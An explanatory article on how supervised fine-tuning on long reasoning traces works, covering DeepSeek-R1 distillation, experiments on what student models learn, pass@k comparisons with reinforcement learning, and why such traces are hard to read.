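# Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces: what it teaches a language model and what it does not

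## How supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces trains a language model to work through a problem at length before answering it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text between the question and the final answer. The training data are problems paired with long worked solutions, and the model learns to predict each solution one token at a time, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. People write some of the traces, but most come from another model. Training one model (the student) on traces written by another (the teacher) is called distillation. In the best-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on traces from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

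The method is attractive because a large reasoning model is expensive to run, and a small student trained on its traces may solve many of the same problems for much less. Two things about it remain puzzling. The traces look like a person thinking aloud, yet people find the long ones hard to read. It is also unclear whether a student that produces such text has picked up something like human reasoning or only patterns particular to certain models. Both puzzles depend on what the training rewards, which is simple enough to write down in full.

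### Tokens, pretraining and base models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

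In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at every position. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. It could produce the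 right answer, but it had not learned to give that answer and stop.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with checked answers is one way to build on a base model. The model writes its own attempts at a problem without being shown a solution, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. *State over Tokens* (2025), an analysis of what the tokens before the answer are for, points out that nothing constrains those tokens as long as they help produce the right answer. This matters for SFT because many teachers, including DeepSeek-R1, learned to write long traces mainly through this kind of RL, so their students copy text that was shaped by checks on final answers.

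### The same loss on different data

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a pretraining text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

L(pretraining) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after seeing all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every token in the text. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal: zero for a token the model was certain of, and larger the less the model expected it. For SFT, take a prompt q and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

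L(SFT) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The SFT loss is the pretraining loss on the prompt and response joined as one text, with the terms for the prompt tokens removed. As *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out, the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a smaller loss means a higher probability of reproducing that exact response.

Some trainers divide the sum by the number of tokens. For a single example, this changes only the scale. But if they average over all the tokens in a batch, a trace of 8,000 tokens counts ten times as much as a trace of 800.

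Leaving the prompt out of the loss is called prompt masking. Lambert's reason for doing it is that the model should learn to write responses and doesn't need to predict what users will ask. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a loss mask removes the prompt's tokens from the loss but leaves them in the input, where every token of the response can still draw on them. Prompt masking is a convention, and Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) question whether it is the best choice.

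Trainers also take smaller steps in SFT than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open family of models, Lambert reports a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, a thirtieth as large. The model's behaviour still changes quickly. One of the book's exercises trains a base model of about a billion weights on human-written prompts and replies. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the new behaviour has to come from the data.

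A training example for reasoning has three parts. The one below is invented and much shorter than real ones, which may run to thousands of tokens.

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A shop sells pens in packs of 6 and packs of 10. Dana buys 7 packs and gets 54 pens. How many packs of 10 did she buy? | No |
| Trace | Let b be the packs of ten, so there are 7 − b packs of six. Try b = 4: 40 + 18 = 58. Too many. Wait, I can solve this directly. 6(7 − b) + 10b = 42 + 4b, and that has to be 54, so 4b = 12 and b = 3. Check: 24 + 30 = 54. Good. | Yes |
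| Answer | 3 | Yes |

In real data, special markers usually show where the trace ends and the answer begins.

Making such data takes little human work. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a teacher writes traces for a large set of hard problems, automatic filters discard some of them, and the student trains on the rest. The most common filter uses problems with known answers. A program samples the teacher one or more times on each problem and keeps only the traces whose final answer is correct. Some trainers apply the same filter to the student's own attempts and train it on those that pass, a method known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

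The filter checks only the final answer. Suppose a teacher had written, "54 ends in 4 and there are 7 packs, so 7 − 4 = 3." The subtraction is right but the reasoning is invalid. The trace still goes into the training set because 3 is the correct answer.

### A worked example

The table shows probabilities the student might assign to the four tokens after "Too" in Dana's trace. The losses use natural logarithms.

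| Target token | Probability | Loss | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| many | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| . (full stop) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.95 |
| , (comma) | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |

The four losses add up to 4.017, and "Wait" alone accounts for three quarters of that.

The last column comes from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. With z for the logits, the loss at one position is −z(target) + log Σ exp(z), where the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The derivative with respect to any one logit is that token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) build their account of SFT on this formula in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. For "Wait" the gradient is 0.05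 − 1 = −0.95. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logit for "Wait", with a push nearly ten times as large as the one for "many".

Raising the probability of the teacher's token lowers the probability of other tokens. Suppose the student had put a probability of 0.60 on "Try" at the point where the teacher wrote "Wait". The logit for "Try" then gets a downward push of 0.60, even though "Try b = 3" would have solved the problem immediately.

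These are gradients with respect to the logits, and the change in the weights also depends on the rest of the network. In general, though, a student model learns most from the tokens to which it assigned low probability. In real traces a small fraction of high-loss tokens supplies most of the training signal, according to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), while routine arithmetic supplies little.

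### Likeness to the text

The formula does not depend on whether a token is true, so only the choice of training text can make SFT favor true tokens over false ones. Suppose the teacher had made a mistake in the check and written "24 + 30 = 64", and the student gave "64" a probability of 0.01 and "54" a probability of 0.97. Training would push "64" up by 0.99 and "54" down by 0.97. The false token gets a bigger push than any token in the table above because a competent student gives it such a low probability. The answer filter would not catch the mistake, since the final answer is still 3.

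Correct traces cause a milder form of the same problem, because most questions have several good solutions and the loss rewards only the one in the trace. Xie and colleagues argue that this can make the model overconfident and damage what it learned in pretraining. Results from Miao and colleagues are consistent with this concern. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on 10,000 worked solutions and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary SFT raised its average score from 10.65% to only 13.48% and lowered its score on four of the six sets. A variant called DFT reached an average of 24.19% with the same data.

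DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token. In the worked example, the push on "Wait" drops from 0.95 to about 0.05, and the strongest push, 0.25, is now on the full stop. So a method that largely ignores the most surprising tokens did much better than one that concentrates on them. But the experiment used ordinary worked solutions, and a student learning a new habit from long traces may need the tokens that DFT plays down. Xie and colleagues object more generally that a token may have a low probability because it is one arbitrary choice among many or because the student lacks the knowledge SFT is meant to supply, and DFT treats both cases alike.

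### The small weight of the answer

If a trace has 8,000 tokens and the answer after it has 20, the answer supplies 20 of the 8,020 terms in the loss, or about 0.25%. A student model could therefore imitate traces well, get every answer wrong, and still have a low loss. For example, suppose its loss averages 0.5 per token on the trace, for a total of 4,000. Giving each of the 20 answer tokens a probability of only 0.05 would add about 60 to that total, or 1.5%.

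*Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents this imbalance as a reason to add a second stage of training on the answer tokens alone. The problem is easy to overstate, because after a trace that ends "so b = 3", the student has little to do except copy, and the answer tokens may need hardly any training. The 0.25% figure is better read as showing that SFT on traces is mostly practice at writing traces. The loss barely reflects whether those traces lead to correct answers.

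### Practice on the teacher's text

During training, the student predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the reference trace. If the next token in the trace is "Wait" and the student gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss for that token is high, but the student still predicts the following comma with "Wait" in its context. This method is called teacher forcing. Pretraining uses it too, and the term is unrelated to the teacher model in distillation. At test time, the student continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to recover from. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. RL with checked answers avoids it because the model trains on text it wrote itself.

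Wang and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch. Even after SFT on traces from one of two much larger teachers, their student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (about 4 billion weights), was markedly less confident than the teacher about the teacher's next token. They also compared the student's predictions after its own text with its predictions after the teacher's text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Some of that growth would occur even without errors, since two sound solutions to the same problem also diverge. Their remedy gives a better idea of how much harm the mismatch does. The student starts a solution, and they use the teacher's probabilities to detect where it goes wrong. The training text keeps the student's mistake and follows it with a correction from the teacher. Students trained on such text improved by roughly 3% on average, which suggests that the harm is modest.

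A well-known piece of arithmetic makes it look like one. If a student gets each token right with probability 0.999, and one wrong token ruins the whole solution, a trace of 4,000 tokens comes out right with probability

0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or once in about fifty attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the argument to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and to work by Dziri and colleagues, both from 2023, and then disputes it. The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk. Most tokens in a trace are nearly certain, and the danger sits in a small number of key tokens, such as the choice of a method or the sign of a term. On that view, the chance of failure depends on how many key tokens a solution has, and a longer trace need not have many more of them.

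The result depends more on the other assumption, that any slip ruins the trace. If the student corrects nine slips in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per token, and the chance of a sound trace rises from 0.02 to about 0.67. If it corrects 99 in 100, the chance is about 0.96.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion weights by planting errors in their reasoning on school and competition mathematics. All the models recovered at least some of the time, including those not advertised as trained to correct themselves, but every model except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

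Even so, the claim in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) that under teacher forcing "the model never learns to recover from failure" is too strong for reasoning traces, which may contain failures and recoveries. In Dana's trace, the teacher tries b = 4, finds 58 pens and changes course, so the student trains on an example of recovery. But the mistake is the teacher's, and only tests can show whether the student also learns to recover from its own.

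### Three meanings of "human-like reasoning"

The claim that a model reasons like a human can mean three things. The first is that its text sounds like a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "Wait", "Too many" and "Good". SFT trains this directly, since if the teacher's text sounds this way, a student with a low loss will too. The second is that the model proceeds by steps a person could check. A student can learn this from a teacher that reasons in such steps, but the loss treats copying a bad step the same as copying a good one. The third and most demanding is that the process inside the model resembles the one in people. The loss doesn't measure this resemblance, because it depends only on the network's output probabilities, and very different internal processes can produce the same probabilities.

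A reasoning trace can have three distinct properties. It is readable if a person can follow it with reasonable effort. It is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, so that the trace derives the answer. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer.

A trace can be readable, valid or faithful without having the other two properties. The argument that 54 ends in 4, so 7 − 4 = 3, is readable but not valid, though it would be faithful if the model had actually found its answer that way. A correct derivation in unexplained symbols, with four abandoned attempts in the middle, may be valid but nearly unreadable. A model that remembered Dana's problem from its pretraining text could write out the algebra and then give the answer it already had. That trace would be readable and valid but not faithful.

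Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to judge, because the model and the reader use the same tokens differently. *State over Tokens* distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which the model takes in as it computes what comes next, from the reasoning text, which is how an English reader interprets them. The tokens can be useful to the model in ways that their English meaning does not convey. A reader can check whether Dana's trace is valid by working through the steps by hand, but to find out whether it is faithful, a researcher has to interfere with the model, for instance by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

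## DeepSeek-R1's traces copied into smaller models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it trained the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nature later published a revised version. Most of the paper is about RL, but while developing R1, DeepSeek also assembled about 800,000 training samples and used them to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. These models scored so well on mathematics and programming that the method spread quickly. In July 2026 the newsletter The Sequence (2026) described distillation of reasoning models as one of the most common techniques in frontier AI.

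### How DeepSeek made the traces

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and applied RL with checked answers without any SFT beforehand. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for marking off the reasoning from the answer, and training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

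advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

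Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for school students with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer. During training, R1-Zero's traces grew to thousands of tokens, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while going back over its work. DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this, although the company acknowledges that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

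R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the base model and built R1 in four stages.

| Stage | What the model trained on | AIME 2024 afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | 59.0 |
| RL | Its own attempts, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language | 74.0 |
| SFT | 804,745 samples, most of them reasoning traces | 78.1 |
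| RL | Its own attempts, with rewards for correct answers and for replies that people prefer | 79.8 |

The first row already shows a large gain from SFT. A few thousand traces raised the base model's score from 15.6% (its score at the start of the R1-Zero run) to 59.0%.

Those traces came from R1-Zero indirectly. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted this style mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns altogether, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and is no sign of human-like intelligence. So a student that sounds like R1 has partly picked up a style that human editors chose, though some of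 that style came from R1-Zero, which was already writing "wait" before the editing.

The 804,745 samples come from the third stage. The model from the first round of RL wrote several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many come from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples but 92% of the roughly 4.3 billion tokens, because their traces are long, averaging about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code. When the loss counts every token equally, nearly all the training is therefore on mathematics and code.

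### The six students

DeepSeek trained the six students on this set with plain SFT. It left out RL to show what distillation could do alone, and noted that adding RL would probably raise the scores substantially. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were leading models of 2024 that did not write long traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
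|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
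| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME, GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

DeepSeek was struck that a model with only 1.5 billion weights could beat the best closed models, but it did so only in mathematics. Its score was three times GPT-4o's on AIME but only about half of GPT-4o's on programming, and it was far behind on science. Science questions depend more on knowledge, which a very small model has less room to store, and the training set had only about 10,000 samples in science and engineering. The student's pretraining also seems to matter, since the Llama student with 70 billion weights did no better on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

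Small differences on AIME mean little, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of a single model on AIME 2024 that scored from 60.0% to 80.0%, averaging about 71%. *DeepDistill* (2025), a later attempt to improve on DeepSeek's recipe, trained a 72B model only by SFT. The model scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%, so the two are level on this exam. On GPQA Diamond the student was still almost six points behind, at 65.7% against 71.5%.

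### Traces compared with direct RL

R1-Zero had learned to reason without a teacher, so DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do the same. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student, with RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the student trained on traces. The student also scored higher on the other three tests, by 2.7 points on MATH-500, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench.

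Smaller models gained even less from RL. In DeepSeek's early trials, a 7B model and a 16B model showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, reached 22.3% after RL, but the 7B student reached 55.5%.

The comparison favours distillation partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, a model with 671 billion weights that had to go through RL before there were any traces to copy. DeepSeek concludes only that distillation is the economical way to make a good small model, and that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL. RL-trained models of this size can also score above 47.0% on AIME 2024. *DeepDistill* lists QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that it classes as RL-trained, at 79.5%.

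### A student trained on 920 traces

The DeepSeek students trained on so much text that it is hard to tell what they learned from it. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller and more informative experiment in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 write one response to each. They kept every response, including the roughly 134 with wrong answers (R1's accuracy was 85.4%). They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the set for five passes, or 295 training steps.

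The base model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024, and the student scored 61.2%. Hu and colleagues compared the student with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL alone, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. The best of these, DAPO-32B, scored 50.6%. All these scores are averages over 32 runs. Single runs of the kind listed in *Evaluation is All You Need* typically differ from their average by about six points, and averaging 32 runs reduces that error to about one point, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the student and DAPO-32B.

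The training and test problems come from the same competition, but that can't fully explain the gain, because some of the RL models had also trained on old AIME problems and the student improved on other tests too. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, another school competition, its score rose from 1.9% to 34.6%. That round took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so the problems could not have been in the base model's pretraining data.

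Some RL models also had faults that lowered their scores on other benchmarks. DAPO-32B had been trained only on problems with whole-number answers. On one MATH-500 problem it worked out a fraction and then gave a whole number as its final answer, and on a multiple-choice science question it chose C and then answered "3". Its MATH-500 score, 68.0%, was slightly below the base model's. This fault doesn't affect AIME, where all answers are whole numbers.

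### The words the student picked up

Hu and colleagues counted words in the models' answers to AIME 2024 to find out what the 920 traces had taught. They sorted the words into three groups: conversational words such as "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe"; connectors such as "but", "therefore" and "alternatively"; and mathematical words such as "define", "substitute" and "simplify".

The base model mostly worked through problems in numbered or otherwise orderly steps, with very few conversational words and few connectors. The student often used "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", in a pattern that closely matched R1's. DAPO-32B still wrote much like the base model and almost never used "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively".

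The student also wrote about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 1,150 for the base model, and longer answers contain more of most words. But length cannot explain the contrast with DAPO-32B, because the student's answers were less than twice as long as DAPO-32B's and the two models used mathematical words about equally often.

Fine-tuning on R1's traces makes "wait" more common because the word appears often in the traces and the base model gave it a low probability. RL has no such text to learn from, so it can make "wait" more common only if the model already writes the word occasionally and the attempts that contain it succeed more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that this happened in R1-Zero because its much larger base model already reflected on its work more often, though they leave the question open.

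The counts do not show whether the words help. A student could write "wait" where R1 tends to write it and still not reconsider anything.

### What happened when the words were unavailable

Hu and colleagues therefore blocked 16 words and phrases while the student generated its answers, without changing its weights. The list included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "alternatively" and "hmm", as well as "but", "however", "though", "another", "okay" and "me".

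| Test | Base model (%) | Student (%) | Student with words banned (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 75% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 84% |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 91% |

The last column shows the share of the student's original lead over the base model that remains. The table omits AIME 2025 because the paper gives two different scores for the unrestricted student, 50.0% and 52.9%.

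The ban lowered the student's score on AIME 2024 by 10.9 points, to the same level as DAPO-32B. The student still kept most of its gains from SFT. Its scores fell most on the two competitions, where a solver is most likely to start with a wrong approach and have to abandon it.

The student also expressed the same turns in other ways. Its usual opening, "Okay, so I need to find", became "Alright, so I need to find". One AIME problem was to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The restricted student began in English, but where it might have written "but", it switched to Chinese and wrote that the method could be slow and that a better one might exist. Later it wrote, again in Chinese, "But wait, we may have missed some cases."

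The way a program blocks tokens is enough to explain why the student switches to Chinese, though Hu and colleagues describe it as actively trying to get round the ban. The program sets a blocked token's probability to zero and scales up the others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that at some point the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.55, "But" 0.20, "So" 0.15 and the Chinese word for "but" 0.10. With the first two blocked, "So" rises to 0.60 and the Chinese word to 0.40. The student now turns back in 40% of cases instead of 85%, and always in Chinese.

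Even on this account, the switch to Chinese is good evidence that the student learned more than a list of words. R1 solved these problems in English, so SFT was hardly training the student to write the Chinese for "but wait". The Chinese phrase must have become more likely at such points because the network treats the Chinese and English expressions alike, and SFT had strengthened the tendency to stop and reconsider. However, the paper prints only one such example and does not report how often the switch happened.

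The size of the drop is harder to interpret. "But", "another" and "me" are ordinary words, and banning them forces the student into clumsy text unlike anything in its training. Some of the lost points may come from that disruption. Banning an equally long list of unrelated common words would have been a useful control. But the student kept turning back by other means, so the test understates how much it depends on turning back. The 10.9 points are a rough estimate of what the words contribute and don't measure the value of the habit. Removing such words from the training traces would instead test whether a student needs them to learn.

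Hu and colleagues also tried to count the habit directly. They asked GPT-4o to mark each change of approach and each self-check or expression of self-doubt in an answer. The student averaged 7.9 changes of approach and 7.6 checks or doubts per AIME 2024 answer. Under the ban, these figures fell to 4.4 and 4.6, still more than in the RL models. But the instructions to GPT-4o gave phrases like "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as examples, so removing the word "wait" could lower the count even if the student reconsidered just as often.

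*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that RL made small models more accurate and their answers more direct, with no noticeable increase in length or in words such as "wait" and "alternatively". So the number of such words in a trace is a poor measure of how well a model reasons. In a new version of their study, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) still attributed the student's success to the frequent changes of approach and self-checks. The ban is stronger evidence for that explanation than the counts are, because it shows the effect of changing what the student writes.

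### New abilities or old ones brought out

The small number of traces suggests that they mostly brought out what the base model could already do, since 295 training steps seem too few to teach much mathematics. The base model's results also suggest untapped ability. Given eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, it solved 46.9% at least once, compared with 16.8% in a single attempt. Its score also depended on the text placed around the question, and was only 5.8% with the prompt format that Hu and colleagues used for training.

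HMMT is less favourable to this view. Eight attempts there took the base model only to 10.0%, while the student solved 34.6% in one. Perhaps the base model needed many more attempts, and that is the idea behind the test in Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for k in the hundreds. If a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

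pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds with probability 0.92. Allowing many attempts (a large k) therefore shows which problems a model can solve, even if it rarely does.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. On a test with two problems, for example, RL might raise a model's probability of solving one from 0.30 to 0.90 and lower its probability of solving the other from 0.01 to 0.

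| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in real models, on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The RL models led at k = 1, but their base models caught up and passed them as k rose. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On AIME 2024, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their RL versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL, as researchers then practised it, made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not enable them to solve new ones.

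A model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. In a set of school word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one trace with correct reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The programming results also suggest this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

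Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead as the number of attempts per problem (k) increased, and it solved problems that the base model did not solve within the attempts allowed. The researchers took this as evidence that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

How the two training methods work gives some reason to expect this. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 85% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to RL. SFT trains the student on a full solution, however unlikely the student was to find it.

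Kim, Shrestha and colleagues respond to this debate in *RLVR vs. Distillation*. They agree that RL often fails to improve pass@k, while distillation can raise both accuracy and pass@k. They explain that RL improves accuracy on the easier questions but lowers it on the hardest ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, they trace this to the rule by which RL updates the model. There they also point out that a teacher's trace shows a way of working, such as trying small cases or checking a result, and may also contain a theorem or trick that the student did not know.

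That distinction weakens the conclusion about the 7B student. DeepSeek trained it on about 600,000 samples in mathematics and code, which could have taught it facts and methods as well as habits. The student's wider reach shows that distillation can add something, but the comparison does not show whether the student learned to reason better or just learned more mathematics. The comparison also covers only one student and one base model.

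"New" has a limited meaning here as well. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so it could in principle produce almost any solution. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will probably all fail, and a student that solves the problem half the time will appear to have gained an ability. In practice it has, although the base model could already solve the problem on rare occasions.

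The student trained on 920 examples would be a better subject for this test, because a smaller set of traces can teach less new mathematics. Hu and colleagues gave it at most eight attempts per problem. At eight, it scored 82.7% on AIME 2024 against its base model's 46.9%, and 65.0% on HMMT against 10.0%. Eight attempts are too few to show whether the base model would catch up, since the RL models in Yue and colleagues' tests also led when attempts were few. If the base model caught up after several hundred attempts, the traces would mainly have made existing abilities reliable; if it did not, even a small set of traces would have widened the range of problems the student could solve.

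## Why long traces are hard to read

The reasoning traces used to train DeepSeek's student models to solve competition problems are hard for people to read, both because they are long and because of how the teacher model learned to write.

### Rewards for the answer and not the prose

RL with checked answers scores a whole attempt by its final answer. If one attempt reaches the correct answer in ten clean lines and another reaches it after three false starts and a page of repeated arithmetic, both earn the same reward. Training therefore makes the false starts more probable along with the steps that worked.

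When reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but not clear writing, a model's prose stays clear only if pretraining already made clear prose likely or if clarity helps the model reach correct answers. Traces also grow, as R1-Zero's did, if longer attempts succeed more often. A student model fine-tuned on such traces also copies their clutter.

### Length, repetition and backtracking

The mathematics traces in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100 tokens. Reading one takes about 19 minutes at three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, not including time to check the algebra.

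Much of the text is repetition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared each sentence of a trace with all the sentences before it. In R1 and two other wordy models, 16% to 31% of sentences nearly restated an earlier one. Repeating a calculation is sensible when it catches a mistake, but readers can't safely skip a passage because they can't know in advance whether it will contain anything new.

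Backtracking makes a trace harder to read than repetition does. In Dana's trace it is easy to remember that b = 4 failed, because "Too many" comes straight after it. The student trained on 920 traces changed its approach about eight times per AIME problem. In a trace like that, a value from the second approach may be wrong, correct but irrelevant, or needed for the final answer, and often no phrase marks which. The network can draw on every earlier token at each step, but a person has to remember or scroll back. Textbook solutions avoid this problem by leaving out failed attempts.

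### R1-Zero's mixed languages

R1-Zero's base model was trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, and its traces sometimes mixed the two, which makes them hard to follow for a person who knows only one of the languages. The mixing may have done the model little harm, since the word ban in the previous section suggested that a network can treat equivalent phrases in the two languages alike.

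DeepSeek used two remedies when it built R1. It began with SFT on readable starter data, the few thousand rewritten traces described earlier, and during RL it added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace for an English question with 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones earns a language reward of 0.95 on top of the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek tested the language reward by running RL on its 7B student with and without it. The traces stayed consistent in language with the reward but became increasingly mixed without it as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

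The drop in performance is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, because any second reward can pull training away from the first. The language reward also fixes only one readability problem. It works because a program can count the words in a given language, whereas a confusing order of steps is much harder to measure. R1's traces kept to one language but were still long, repetitive and full of changes in direction.

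### Shorthand and near-empty traces in 2026

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card, and some 2026 cards discuss how readable the model's raw traces are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes its traces as denser than those of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing. On rare occasions, whole passages were almost completely illegible.

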